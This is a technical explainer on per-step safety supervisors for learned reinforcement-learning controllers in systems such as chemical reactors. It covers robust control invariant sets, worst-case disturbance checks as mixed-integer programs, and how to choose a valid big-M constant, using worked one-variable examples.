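# Checking each action of a learned controller with a mixed-integer program: the stability guarantee and its assumptions

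## Learned controllers, disturbances and two meanings of stability

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into actions, such as setting the coolant temperature of a chemical reactor or the braking force of a car. Engineers have usually derived such rules from a mathematical model of the system, whereas reinforcement learning finds them by trial and error. A training program tries out actions, mostly in simulation, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the rule (the policy) to collect more reward in the long run. The resulting learned controller is typically a neural network, and it runs quickly because the heavy computation happens during training. But training does not prevent it from occasionally proposing an action that drives the system out of its safe operating region.

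A safety supervisor checks each action that a learned controller proposes before the system receives it. In *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023) designed one for chemical processes. Their supervisor allows an action only if no disturbance within a known bound could then push the system out of a safe set computed in advance. They pose this test as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. From it they derive a guarantee that the system never leaves the safe set, provided that the model and the disturbance bound are correct.

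### State, action and disturbance

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. In the simulated reactor that Bo and colleagues use as their test case, these are the concentration of the reactant and the temperature of the mixture. The action u is what the controller sets, here the temperature of the coolant, which can range from 285 to 315 kelvin. The disturbance w covers influences that the controller does not choose. In the reactor, these are fluctuations in the concentration and temperature of the incoming stream, which depend on upstream equipment.

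A digital controller acts at regular instants and holds its action constant in between. The interval between two actions is the sampling time, 6 seconds for the reactor. A discrete-time model predicts the state one sampling time ahead:

x⁺ = f(x, u, w)

Here x⁺ is the next state and f is a known function. When the supervisor checks an action, x and u are known, but w for the next interval is not. Bo and colleagues therefore assume only that w lies in a known, bounded set W at every step. For the reactor, W allows deviations of up to 0.1 moles per litre and 2 kelvin. They need no probabilities for the values in W because the supervisor accounts for all of them. The model together with every w in W is called the worst-case model.

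A system with a single state variable is enough to show most of what follows:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.2

The state x must satisfy |x| ≤ 5 at all times. With no control action and no disturbance, it grows by 20% per step, so from x = 1 it passes 5 on the ninth step. The controller can push the state back by at most 1 per step, and the disturbance can cancel up to 0.2 of that.

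A computer must be able to test whether a state meets a requirement or lies in a safe set. Both are therefore usually written as a polytope, a region with flat faces, in the form {x : Ax ≤ b}. Each row of the matrix A, with the matching entry of b, gives one linear inequality and so one face. A state belongs to the polytope if it satisfies all the inequalities. The requirement |x| ≤ 5 has two faces, x ≤ 5 and −x ≤ 5. The reactor's operating limits have four and form a rectangle, since concentration and temperature each have a lower and an upper limit. The difference Ax − b also gives the amount by which a state violates each inequality. For x = 5.3 the two entries are 0.3 and −10.3, so the state is 0.3 above the upper limit and 10.3 above the lower one.

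### Why training alone gives no guarantee

Training visits a finite number of states, but even the interval from −5 to 5 contains infinitely many. A neural network interpolates between the states it has visited, usually well but sometimes badly. Bo and colleagues trained twenty reactor policies for two million simulated steps each, with a lower reward whenever the state left the safe set. They then tested the policies without a supervisor or disturbances. Every policy let the state leave the safe set in some test episodes, from 0.02% of episodes for the best policy to 13.90% for the worst.

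More testing would narrow the uncertainty without removing it. A policy that completed 10,000 test episodes without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, by the usual 95% confidence bound. This bound holds only if operation resembles the test. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to fly a small fixed-wing aircraft around vertical cylinders. The policy reached its goal without a violation in 81% of simulated rooms of the kind it had trained on. The rate fell to 46% when one horizontal bar was added to each room, and it was 40% on the real aircraft over ten obstacle layouts.

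Penalising violations more heavily during training does not rule them out, because reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, and a rare violation may barely lower that expectation. Suppose that a bold action earns 10 more than a cautious one but causes a violation once in a thousand times, at a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty is only 1, so the bold action has the higher expected reward. Raising the penalty to 20,000 reverses the choice, but the bold action would still be preferred if it caused violations rarely enough.

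The penalty weight needed to enforce a constraint depends on the penalty's form. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy training, notes that smooth penalties, such as quadratic ones, generally reproduce a hard constraint exactly only as their weight goes to infinity. Certain non-smooth penalties do so at a finite weight, under further conditions. Very large weights also make training noisier and can leave the policy overcautious. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) gives a more favourable result, that for any tolerance fixed in advance, some finite penalty makes the optimal policy safe to within that tolerance. This qualifies the claim that penalties merely discourage violations, but it applies to the optimal policy, which training only approximates. As Polevoy and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that the approximation respects the constraint, especially in conditions that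 training did not cover.

### Certifying a policy or checking an action

One can try to prove two different guarantees for a learned policy. The more ambitious is that the policy is safe from every state in some region, proved before the policy is used. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) frames this task as combining the policy, the system model and the property of interest into a single function F, then proving that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box of states. The verifier computes a lower bound on F over the whole box. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and tries again on the pieces, where the bounds are tighter. The difficulty is that the number of pieces can grow rapidly with the number of state variables. Halving a box along every axis gives 4 pieces with two state variables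 and 4,096 with twelve. Practical verifiers choose their splits far more selectively, but they still face this growth.

Another method follows sets of states through time. The verifier starts from a box of initial states, computes a region that is certain to contain every possible next state, and repeats the step from each new region. If none of these regions touches the unsafe states, the policy is safe over the period examined. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) stress in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that the reverse does not hold, because each region is somewhat too large and may touch the unsafe states even when no real trajectory would. After a failed proof, the engineer therefore does not know whether the policy is dangerous or the approximation is too coarse. Retraining changes the policy everywhere, which may add new failures, and the proof has to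 start again.

This kind of verification has improved quickly but still scales poorly. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call scalability "the central obstacle" in *Closing the Loop*, which compares six tools on twelve standard problems. On a unicycle model with four state variables and a horizon of 50 steps, four tools succeeded, taking between 13 seconds and about four and a half hours. No tool produced a result on a quadrotor with twelve state variables or on a spacecraft docking problem with only four.

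The safety supervisor checks a much smaller claim, that this action, at this state, is safe for the next step. Both x and u are then known, and only w remains unknown. The check uses only the action the neural network produced, so it doesn't depend on the network's size or architecture, or on whether the policy has just changed. For the reactor, Bo and colleagues report an average of 0.20 seconds per check on a desktop computer, well within the 6-second sampling time.

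When each action is checked during operation, the computer must repeat the check at every step and finish before the action is due, whereas a certified policy needs no such supervision. The state measurement and the model must be correct during operation, and the supervisor needs a fallback for when an action fails the check. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the common assumption of such methods, which is that one can evaluate whether an action is safe in a given state.

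That is hard because the damage from an action may appear only several steps later. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that is already travelling too fast to stop before an obstacle, and no action can now prevent a collision. The one-variable system has such states too. The state x = 4.5 meets the requirement |x| ≤ 5, but if the disturbance is +0.2 at every step, the state moves to 4.6, 4.72, 4.86 and then 5.04, even if the controller pushes back as hard as it can. A supervisor that checked only whether the next state was within the limit of 5 would detect the problem too late.

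Bo and colleagues avoid this by testing whether the next state lies in a robust control invariant set, called the "safe set" from here on. From each state in this set, at least one action keeps the next state inside the set, whatever w in W occurs. In the example, the safe set is the interval from −4 to 4. This approach still requires reasoning about all states, but for the physical system rather than the policy. That reasoning has to be done only once, as long as the system and its disturbances stay the same, and it applies to any controller connected later.

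### One pass through the loop

At each sampling instant, the supervisor receives the measured state, say x = 3.5, and the learned controller proposes an action, say u = −0.3. The supervisor then searches W for the disturbance that would do most to push the next state out of the safe set. A nominal check, which assumes w = 0, would pass this action because it predicts a next state of 4.2 − 0.3 = 3.9, inside the set. But with w = 0.2 the next state is 4.1, which is outside, so the supervisor rejects the action.

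If the controller had proposed u = −0.5, the next state would have fallen between 3.5 and 3.9, and the supervisor would have applied the action unchanged. After a rejection, the design of Bo and colleagues immediately retrains the policy and lets it propose again. If no acceptable action appears within a set number of attempts, the supervisor takes a backup action from a stored table of actions already known to be safe. The loop starts again at the next instant.

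### Staying inside and settling down

This loop ensures invariance, meaning that the state never leaves the safe set. Bo and colleagues call this "stability" and say explicitly that they mean keeping the state in the set. In the earlier conference paper, *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, Bo, Yin and Liu (2023) likewise used departure from the set as the criterion for instability.

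In much of control theory, stability has a different meaning. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) defines it as convergence, meaning that the state must approach a specified region and eventually stay there with probability 1. Its example is a pendulum that a controller has to balance upright. Small disturbances can knock the pendulum over again after it swings up, so a proof that it reaches the upright position does not show that it stays there.

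Neither property implies the other. In the one-variable system, the policy u = −0.2x cancels the growth exactly and leaves x⁺ = x + w, so the state drifts with the disturbances. If a supervisor stepped in near the edges, the state would stay between −4 and 4 for ever but might never settle. A reactor whose temperature swung by several kelvin indefinitely would be stable in the same sense, provided that it stayed in the safe set. Conversely, a state that starts at 4.9 can break the requirement by rising to 5.08 despite the strongest possible control input, and still converge if a run of favourable disturbances brings it back and it settles near zero.

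Invariance is the natural goal for a supervisor that looks one step ahead, because it can be checked one step at a time. If the state starts in the safe set and every action keeps the next state there, the state never leaves. This check does not establish convergence, which also requires a quantity, such as a measure of distance from the target, that can be shown to shrink over successive steps.

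## The safe set: states from which some action withstands every disturbance

### Within the limits but beyond rescue

Like the one-variable system at 4.5, the reactor can be within its limits when no action can keep it there. Bo and colleagues require its temperature to stay between 345 and 355 kelvin and its concentration between 0 and 1 mole per litre. Suppose the mixture is at 352 kelvin and the concentration has fallen to 0.05 moles per litre. Both values are within the limits. But the reaction releases heat in proportion to the reactant present, and so little reactant cannot replace the heat lost to the coolant, which can be no warmer than 315 kelvin. With the warmest coolant and no disturbance, the reactor's equations give about 347 kelvin after one sampling time and 343 after two. A supervisor that only compared the next state with the limits would allow the first action, but six seconds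 later no action could keep the temperature from falling below 345 kelvin.

If there is too much reactant, the reaction releases heat faster than even the coldest coolant can remove it, and the temperature rises out of control. Bo and colleagues find that the largest set of states in which the undisturbed reactor can remain therefore covers the whole temperature range but only part of the concentration range.

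In both systems the cause is the limited strength of the control. *Computing control invariant sets of nonlinear systems* (Decardi-Nelson and Liu, 2022) makes the same point about chemical processes in general. If the one-variable controller could push by 1.2 per step instead of 1, it could hold the state at 5 against the worst disturbance, and every state within the limits would belong to the safe set.

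"Beyond rescue" here means that no action is guaranteed to work. Without disturbances, pushing back at full strength would bring the state from 4.5 to below 4 in four steps, but this is not guaranteed because W allows a disturbance of +0.2 at every step.

### Choosing the action before the disturbance is known

A set R of states within the limits is robust control invariant if it meets this condition:

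for every x in R there is an action u in U such that, for every w in W, f(x, u, w) is in R.

U is the set of actions available to the controller. The three phrases follow the order of events. The controller measures x and commits to u before the disturbance for that interval acts, so a single action has to work against every w.

Bo and colleagues' definition leaves this order unclear. They first define a control invariant set for a system without disturbances, where every state in the set must have some action that keeps the next state in the set. They then call a set robust if it is control invariant for all w in W. Read literally, this allows a different action for each disturbance. Decardi-Nelson and Liu (2020), in *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems*, avoid the ambiguity by requiring a rule u = μ(x), which depends only on the state and so cannot respond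 to w. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, also require a single action that works for every disturbance. Their governor replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

In the one-variable system, the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 would qualify as a safe set if the controller could measure w before acting. It could then choose u = −1.2x − w, which never exceeds 0.32 in size and puts the next state at exactly 0. A controller that has to act first can only set the centre of the range in which the next state will fall. Because w can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2, that range is 0.4 wide and cannot fit into an interval 0.2 wide. The interval therefore does not qualify, and a supervisor that used it as its safe set would reject every action.

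### The largest safe set of the example

For a symmetric interval from −r to r, the hardest state is the edge, x = r. The best action there is −1 and the worst disturbance is +0.2. The next state stays inside if

1.2r − 1 + 0.2 ≤ r,

which gives 0.2r ≤ 0.8 and so r ≤ 4. The interval must also be at least 0.4 wide to absorb the disturbance. Every r from 0.2 to 4 therefore gives a safe set, and the largest is [−4, 4].

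No other safe set reaches further. Against the worst disturbance, even the strongest push takes a state x to 1.2x − 0.8, and

(1.2x − 0.8) − 4 = 1.2(x − 4).

So any distance above 4 grows by 20% per step. Starting from 4.01, the state can stay within the limits for 25 steps, but it passes 5 on the 26th. The same holds below −4.

In this example, the wrong order of action and disturbance also gives [−4, 4], because a controller at the edge that knew w was +0.2 could still do no better than push at full strength. Testing an algorithm on this example would therefore not reveal the mistake. Testing it with the limits |x| ≤ 0.1 would, because the wrong order then accepts the whole interval even though no safe set exists.

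### Removing states round by round

Few systems yield to a single inequality, so a computer usually has to find the set. The classical method starts with S₀, all the states within the limits, and removes every state from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining one:

Sₖ₊₁ = {x in Sₖ : some u in U keeps f(x, u, w) in Sₖ for every w in W}

Sₖ, the set left after k rounds, contains the states from which the controller can stay within the limits for at least k steps. In the example, the upper edge of the set is at 4 + 1/1.2ᵏ, so it moves from 5 to 4.83, 4.69, 4.58 and 4.48 in the first four rounds. The state 4.5 is still in the set after three rounds and is removed in the fourth, which matches the four steps the system takes to pass the limit from there.

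Li and colleagues use the same recursion to compute the unsafe states instead. They begin with the forbidden states and, in each round, add every state from which, whatever the action, some disturbance leads to a state already collected. In their test case, a car follows another and can accelerate or brake by up to 3 metres per second squared. The disturbance is the acceleration of the car in front, up to 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second and both cars brake as hard as the model allows, it shrinks by about 33 metres before it stops closing. A gap of 30 metres at that closing speed is therefore already unrecoverable.

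If a round removes nothing, the remaining states form a safe set by definition, and it is the largest one. The recursion may never reach such a round. In the example, 1/1.2ᵏ shrinks but never reaches zero, so every round removes something. Li and colleagues stop after a sufficiently large number of rounds and use the remaining states, which can still include some unrecoverable ones.

### Cells and arrows

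A computer cannot examine infinitely many states one at a time. For linear systems it can handle whole polytopes at once, as Li and colleagues do, but a nonlinear model such as the reactor's bends a polytope into a shape without flat faces. Decardi-Nelson and Liu therefore divide the states within the limits into small boxes, or cells, and approximate the system by a graph, a network of arrows between the cells. Bo and colleagues used this algorithm for the reactor (Liu is an author of both papers). It starts with one cell that covers everything within the limits and repeats four steps:

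1. It halves every remaining cell along one axis, taking a different axis in each round.
2. It fixes one disturbance w and works out, for each cell, the region that the states in the cell can reach under all available actions. It draws an arrow to every cell that this region touches. It then builds a separate graph in the same way for each of the other disturbances.
3. In each graph, it looks for cells from which an endless path of arrows starts. These are the cells that can all reach one another, together with any cell that has a path to them. From every other cell, all paths soon end at a cell whose arrows lead nowhere, which means that the state leaves the region.
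4. It keeps only the cells that survive in every graph.

The graphs are separate because a single graph for all disturbances would include some arrows that exist only when a disturbance pushes in a helpful direction. A cell could then survive by relying on those arrows.

The one-variable system with cells of width 0.1 and w = +0.2 shows how the pruning proceeds. From the cell between 4.9 and 5, the lowest state that the controller can reach is 5.08, so the cell has no arrow and drops out. From the cell between 4.8 and 4.9, the lowest reachable state is 4.96, which lies in the cell already removed, so this cell drops out too. The pruning continues down to 4.6. The cell between 4.5 and 4.6 stays because its lowest state can move to 4.6, the cell's own upper edge, which gives the cell an arrow to itself. Most of the states in that cell must nevertheless leave it in one step. The same pruning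 happens on the negative side for w = −0.2, so the algorithm returns [−4.6, 4.6]. Cells of width 0.01 give [−4.06, 4.06]. Decardi-Nelson and Liu prove that the computed set approaches the largest safe set as the cell width goes to zero.

The algorithm keeps a cell if it has an endless path in each graph, even if the paths in different graphs use different actions. The action can therefore depend on w, contrary to the definition at the start of the same paper. The proofs likewise show that for every w there is a suitable u. To save computing time, Decardi-Nelson and Liu also let the action cancel the disturbance where the model permits it. In the one-variable system that would mean u = v − w, which a controller could apply only if it knew w in advance. With limits of |x| ≤ 0.1, the algorithm would wrongly keep the whole interval.

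It is an open question whether this affects the reactor's set. The two orders may well give the same result when the set is much wider than the effect of the disturbance, as they do for [−4, 4]. The narrow corners would be the places to check, because one disturbance there may require warmer coolant and another colder.

### What the computation costs

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 128 divisions per axis, two variables give 16,384 cells, three give about 2 million, and four give 268 million. Decardi-Nelson and Liu consider the standard algorithm intractable above four state variables. For a system with three variables and 256 divisions per axis, their computation took more than an hour on a laptop, even without disturbances. Including disturbances multiplies the work, because each one considered needs its own graph.

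Drawing the arrows takes most of the computing time. Decardi-Nelson and Liu (2022), in *An efficient implementation of graph-based invariant set algorithm*, reduce this time by subdividing only the cells near the boundary of the current set, since cells deep inside need no finer resolution. On the reactor without disturbances, this made the algorithm about eight times as fast after 20 rounds. The width of the band of cells to subdivide is a matter of judgement. If it is too narrow, the algorithm keeps subdividing cells in a region that it will eventually discard, and it approaches the true boundary more slowly. Spreading the work over several processors and a graphics card separately made the algorithm about three times as fast.

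Systems made of units in a chain allow a larger saving. Decardi-Nelson and Liu split a series of three reactors, with six state variables in all, into overlapping parts and computed a set for each part. They then combined the sets and tested doubtful cells against the full model. The computation took roughly four hours, about 70% of it for combining and testing. The method requires that each unit influence only the next one downstream, and the example included no disturbances. For larger systems without this structure, designers use other descriptions of safety, such as a plan that leads to a known safe region or a trained neural network.

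### Sets that are slightly too large, and sets that are too small

Stopping the recursion early or using cells of finite size gives an outer approximation, a set that contains the largest safe set and some unsafe states. After ten rounds in the example, the set is [−4.16, 4.16], only 4% too wide, but a supervisor that uses it can still accept an unsafe action. If the state is 3 and the learned controller proposes u = 0.35, the next state will lie between 3.75 and 4.15, so the action passes. At 4.15, even the strongest push may lead to 4.18, which is outside the set, so the supervisor has to reject every action. From 4.15, the worst disturbances take the state past 5 on the eleventh step.

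The supervisor correctly found that the next state lay in the set, but no acceptable action existed from that state. Only an invariant set guarantees that such an action exists. Decardi-Nelson and Liu therefore consider their outer approximations of little use for designing a controller.

A subset of a safe set need not be safe, as the interval [−0.1, 0.1] inside [−4, 4] has already shown, so shrinking the set does not by itself add safety. Suppose a car approaches a wall 100 metres from its starting point and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 59 metres and 15 metres per second, it needs 22.5 metres to stop and has 41, so this state belongs to the largest safe set. If an engineer keeps only the states up to 60 metres as a precaution, the car will leave the smaller set within a tenth of a second however hard it brakes. The supervisor would find no acceptable action, although the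 car can still stop before the wall.

A useful inner approximation is a subset that is itself invariant. Decardi-Nelson and Liu compute one by adding an artificial disturbance of up to ε in every direction and stopping the algorithm when a round shrinks the set by no more than ε. The resulting set is invariant because the next state, even with the artificial disturbance added, lies in the set from the previous round. That set exceeds the current one by at most ε, so without the artificial disturbance the next state lies in the current set.

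If we apply the method to the recursion for the one-variable system with ε = 0.02, it stops after 14 rounds and returns [−3.986, 3.986]. This interval is invariant and a little smaller than [−4, 4]. A smaller ε brings the result closer to the largest set but requires more rounds. Decardi-Nelson and Liu use ε = 0.001 in their own examples.

The argument's last step, from "inside when both sides grow by ε" to "inside", is valid for convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, but it can fail for other sets. If a set has a hole narrower than 2ε, growing the set by ε fills the hole, so the set can satisfy the stopping rule even though the next state may land in the hole. The numerical estimates can also be wrong. In both examples, Decardi-Nelson and Liu estimated the region reachable from each cell by following ten points near the cell's edges under five sampled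 actions, which can miss part of the region. They mention interval arithmetic as an alternative, which computes with whole ranges of numbers and can enclose the region with certainty, but usually includes some points outside it. Neither method protects against a wrong disturbance bound, because the algorithm takes W as given.

### From the reactor's cells to a polytope

The graph algorithm returns a collection of cells, but Bo and colleagues' supervisor needs a polytope because its mixed-integer program uses the individual faces. They assume that the safe set is a polytope, but do not explain how they converted the reactor's cells into one or whether they used the algorithm's outer or inner version. They also report no test of whether the resulting polytope is invariant. Their preliminary study, which computed the set without disturbances, leaves the same questions open.

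A likely candidate is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the cells. Decardi-Nelson and Liu draw their computed sets as convex hulls, including the one for the undisturbed reactor. For a linear system with convex limits, the hull adds no unsafe states. A state halfway between two safe states can use the action halfway between theirs, and its next state then lies halfway between two states in the set. In a nonlinear system, the next state need not lie halfway between the other two. Decardi-Nelson and Liu point out that the largest invariant set of a nonlinear system may be non-convex, contain holes or consist of several pieces. In that case the hull includes states that the algorithm had removed.

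The proof by Bo and colleagues assumes a known robust control invariant set, and they have not published evidence that the reactor's polytope is one. The polytope may well be invariant, and the supervised reactor never left it in the simulations.

The missing test would be feasible because there are only two state variables. An engineer could divide the polytope into small cells and, for each cell, search for one coolant temperature that keeps every next state inside the polytope for every w in W, using interval arithmetic to bound the next states. Success in every cell would prove the polytope invariant, regardless of how its faces were obtained. The order of action and disturbance would be correct because the test fixes each cell's temperature before considering the possible values of w. Failure in a cell would be inconclusive, since a finer division might succeed. For a linear system,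 checking the corners is enough. In the one-variable example, that means checking that the action −1 keeps the state at or below 4 when it starts from 4, and that the action +1 keeps it at or above −4 when it starts from −4.

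## The check: searching for the disturbance that defeats the proposed action

With x and u fixed, the check searches W for the most harmful disturbance w. If even this w leaves the next state in the safe set, the action is safe. The check chooses w after u, as the definition of the safe set requires.

### The worst-case margin

Bo and colleagues first write the opponent's aim as maximising the probability that the next state lies outside the safe set. But a given w leads to a single next state, which is either inside or outside, so this probability can only be 0 or 1. They describe it as a conceptual objective and replace it with a quantity that also measures distance. For a safe set {x : Ax ≤ b} with c faces, let

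vᵢ(w) = Aᵢ f(x, u, w) − bᵢ

be the amount by which the next state exceeds the limit of face i. Since violating one face is enough to leave the set, only the largest of the c values matters. The worst-case margin J* is the largest value that any disturbance can produce:

J* = max over w in W of ( max over i of vᵢ(w) )

The supervisor accepts the action if J* ≤ 0. When J* = 0, the worst next state lies on a face of the set, so it is still in the set.

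In the one-variable system, the safe set [−4, 4] has the faces x ≤ 4 and −x ≤ 4. Suppose that the state is 3 and the learned controller proposes u = 0.3. The next state is then 3.9 + w, which gives

v₁(w) = −0.1 + w and v₂(w) = −7.9 − w.

A nominal check predicts a state of 3.9 and accepts the action. But w can be as large as 0.2, which takes the state to 4.1 and v₁ to 0.1. The second face is never close to being violated, so J* = 0.1 and the supervisor rejects the action.

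Only the sign of J* matters for this decision. Its size depends on the units of the faces, and the reactor's faces have different units. If one disturbance could push the concentration 0.2 moles per litre over its limit and another could push the temperature 1 kelvin over, J* would be 1. The temperature violation would count as worse, even though it is a tenth of the permitted temperature range and the concentration violation is a fifth of the permitted concentration range. Rescaling a row of A together with its entry in b leaves the safe set unchanged but can change which disturbance counts as the worst. This affects retraining, because Bo and colleagues train the policy on the next state that the worst disturbance produces.

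### Writing the search as one program

The largest of several values, as a function, has kinks where the face that gives the largest value changes. Many solvers rely on gradients, which do not exist at a kink, so Bo and colleagues introduce a new variable z to represent the largest value.

Two simple ways of defining z fail. If z had to be at least as large as every vᵢ, nothing would stop it from growing without limit, since the program maximises z. (This definition works in problems that minimise the largest value.) If z had to be no larger than any vᵢ, it would stop at the smallest of them. The program would then look for a next state that violates every face at once, and no number is both above 4 and below −4. A single face has to limit z, and the search must be free to choose which one. The program of Bo and colleagues achieves this with one 0-1 variable yᵢ per face:

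maximise z over z, w and y₁, …, y_c, subject to

- z ≤ Aᵢx⁺ − bᵢ + M yᵢ for each face i
- y₁ + … + y_c = c − 1
- each yᵢ is 0 or 1
- x⁺ = f(x, u, w)
- w is in W

The first line contains a large positive number M, called the big-M constant. If yᵢ = 0, the term with M vanishes and face i limits z to vᵢ. If yᵢ = 1, the limit rises by M, and a large enough M makes the limit irrelevant.

The second line forces c − 1 of the variables to be 1, so exactly one face limits z. If the sum were c, no face would limit z, and z would rise to roughly M, which would make the supervisor reject safe actions. If the sum were c − 2, two faces would limit z, and the program would miss any disturbance that violates only one face.

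The last two lines require the next state to follow the model and the disturbance to stay within its bound. Since x and u are constants here, the solver searches only over w, z and the choice of face.

In the example, y₁ and y₂ can be set in two ways. With y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1, the first face limits z to at most −0.1 + w. The largest z is then 0.1, at w = 0.2, provided that M is large enough to remove the other limit. With y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, z is at most −7.7. The program returns the larger result, 0.1, along with the disturbance and the face that produce it.

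### When M is too small

Bo and colleagues say only that M should be "sufficiently large" and give neither a value nor a rule. If M is too small, the supervisor can accept an unsafe action. Take M = 8 in the example. With y₁ = 0, the two limits on z are

z ≤ −0.1 + w and z ≤ −7.9 − w + 8 = 0.1 − w.

At w = 0.2, the most dangerous disturbance, the second limit is −0.1, so z is highest at w = 0.1 instead, where both limits equal 0. The program therefore returns 0, and the supervisor accepts an action that can take the state to 4.1. At M = 8.2 the second limit becomes 0.3 − w, which equals 0.1 at w = 0.2, and the program returns the correct margin.

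| M | Value returned | Decision | Value if each yᵢ may be a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.7 | accept (wrong) | −7.7 |
| 8 | 0 | accept (wrong) | 0 |
| 8.2 | 0.1 | reject | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.1 | reject | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | reject | 499,996 |

With M = 8, the supervisor accepts every action in every state. For any next state x⁺, the limits are x⁺ − 4 and 4 − x⁺ when the first face is active, and −x⁺ − 4 and x⁺ + 4 when the second is active. The two limits in each pair are negatives of each other, so the smaller one can't be positive. The supervisor even accepts u = 1 at x = 4, which takes the state to between 5.6 and 6.

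Tests on a well-behaved policy could easily miss this error, because the program with M = 8 still returns exactly the right margin for every safe action. *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms* (2018) shows by counterexample that, when one optimisation is nested inside another, the common practice of choosing such constants by trial and error can similarly lead to a wrong optimum.

An M that is too small can only make the returned value too low. One face always limits z to its own vᵢ, so z never exceeds the true J*, and any extra limit left by a small M can only lower it. The program searches over disturbances, so a small M can exclude harmful ones and make an action look safer than it is. This is unusual, because in most applications the variables describe a plan. *OptArgus* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in optimisation models, gives the example of a factory schedule covering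 about 100 units of time, where M = 10 may forbid legitimate schedules. The result is a poor schedule or none.

An oversized M makes the solver do more work. A solver usually begins by letting each yᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the answer. This limit, shown in the last column of the table, equals the true margin at M = 8.2. At M = 1,000,000 it is too loose to help, and the solver has to split the problem into cases to get a tighter one. Very large constants also magnify the effect of the solver's rounding tolerances.

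### A rule for choosing M

A valid M follows from bounds on the individual faces. For each face, find numbers ℓᵢ and hᵢ such that ℓᵢ ≤ vᵢ(w) ≤ hᵢ for every w in W. Then

M = (largest hᵢ) − (smallest ℓᵢ)

is large enough. To see why, take the disturbance and the face that produce J*, and set the yᵢ of that face to 0. Every other face then permits z to reach J* if J* ≤ vᵢ(w) + M. This holds because J* is at most the largest hᵢ and vᵢ(w) is at least the smallest ℓᵢ. So the program can reach J*, and it can never exceed it.

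In the example, v₁ lies between −0.3 and 0.1 and v₂ between −8.1 and −7.7. The rule gives M = 0.1 + 8.1 = 8.2, the smallest value that works. But this M was computed for one state and one action. To use a single constant throughout operation, the engineer must find bounds that hold for every state in the safe set and every available action. Over that range, the next state lies between −6 and 6 and each vᵢ between −10 and 2, so M = 12 always suffices. The bounds may be loose, but they must hold in every case, so the largest values seen in a simulation are not enough.

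Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use an encoding with a separate constant for each face. They check whether any small change to an image can make a neural network classify it wrongly, which has the same structure as the safety check, with the image in place of the state and the change in place of the disturbance. Their constant for entry i is the highest upper bound among the other entries minus the lower bound of entry i. They also drop any entry that can never be the largest. In the example, v₂ is at most −7.7 and v₁ is at least −0.3, so the second face can be dropped and the program needs no 0-1 variables.

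Their encoding also requires z to be at least as large as every entry, a condition that the program of Bo and colleagues omits. This condition matters when the maximum is an intermediate result in a larger calculation, where a value that is too low could be as misleading as one that is too high. The safety check maximises z itself, so it needs only the upper limits on z.

### One linear program per face

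If the upper bounds hᵢ are exact, the largest of them is J*, and the mixed-integer program has nothing left to compute. This is because the two maximisations in the definition of J* can change places:

max over w of ( max over i of vᵢ(w) ) = max over i of ( max over w of vᵢ(w) )

For any disturbance w and any face i, vᵢ(w) is at most the maximum of vᵢ over all disturbances, which is at most the right-hand side. This holds for every pair of w and i, so the left-hand side is no larger than the right. Likewise, vᵢ(w) is at most the largest value over all faces at that w, which is at most the left-hand side, so the right-hand side is no larger than the left. The two sides are therefore equal, and both are the highest value over all pairs of a disturbance and a face. The proof requires only that the maxima exist, which is the case if f is continuous in w and W is closed and bounded.

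The search therefore splits into c separate problems, each of which computes how far the disturbance can push the state beyond one face. Zagorowska, Falugi and colleagues (2023) split their worst-case search the same way in *Automatic scenario generation for efficient solution of robust optimal control problems*, where they look for disturbances that break the constraints of a whole control plan.

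How hard the c problems are depends on how w enters the model. Suppose that the model is affine in w, so that for the given x and u it has the form

f(x, u, w) = p + Ew.

The vector p is the nominal next state, and the matrix E describes how strongly each component of the disturbance acts. Both may depend in any way on x and u, because x and u are known. Each vᵢ is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the components of w. If W is a polytope, maximising vᵢ is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and no whole-number variables.

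The program of Bo and colleagues solves the same c linear programs in a different form. Its 0-1 variables can be set in only c ways, one for each face that can remain active, and with a valid M, each setting reduces the program to the linear program for that face. The 0-1 variables are convenient because they let the engineer pass a single problem to the solver and receive the margin, the disturbance and the face together. Solving the c linear programs separately and keeping the largest result gives the same information and requires no M, so the error described above cannot occur.

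If W is a box, with each component wⱼ between −dⱼ and dⱼ, even the linear programs are unnecessary. The worst disturbance for face i sets every component to one end of its range, at dⱼ if its weight is positive and at −dⱼ if it is negative. This gives

J* = max over i of ( Aᵢp − bᵢ + Σⱼ |(AᵢE)ⱼ| dⱼ ).

In the example, the first face gives 3.9 − 4 + 0.2 = 0.1 and the second gives −3.9 − 4 + 0.2 = −7.7, so J* is again 0.1. With two disturbances, as in the reactor, a computer needs only a few multiplications per face.

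For other polytopes, one can test the corners of W. If the model is affine in w and the next state lies in a polytope for every corner of W, it lies in that polytope for every w in W. *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this property in a newer version of the governor, which also allows for uncertain model parameters. Corners are a poor choice for a box with many components, since a box in 20 dimensions has over a million of them, whereas the closed form adds up 20 terms per face.

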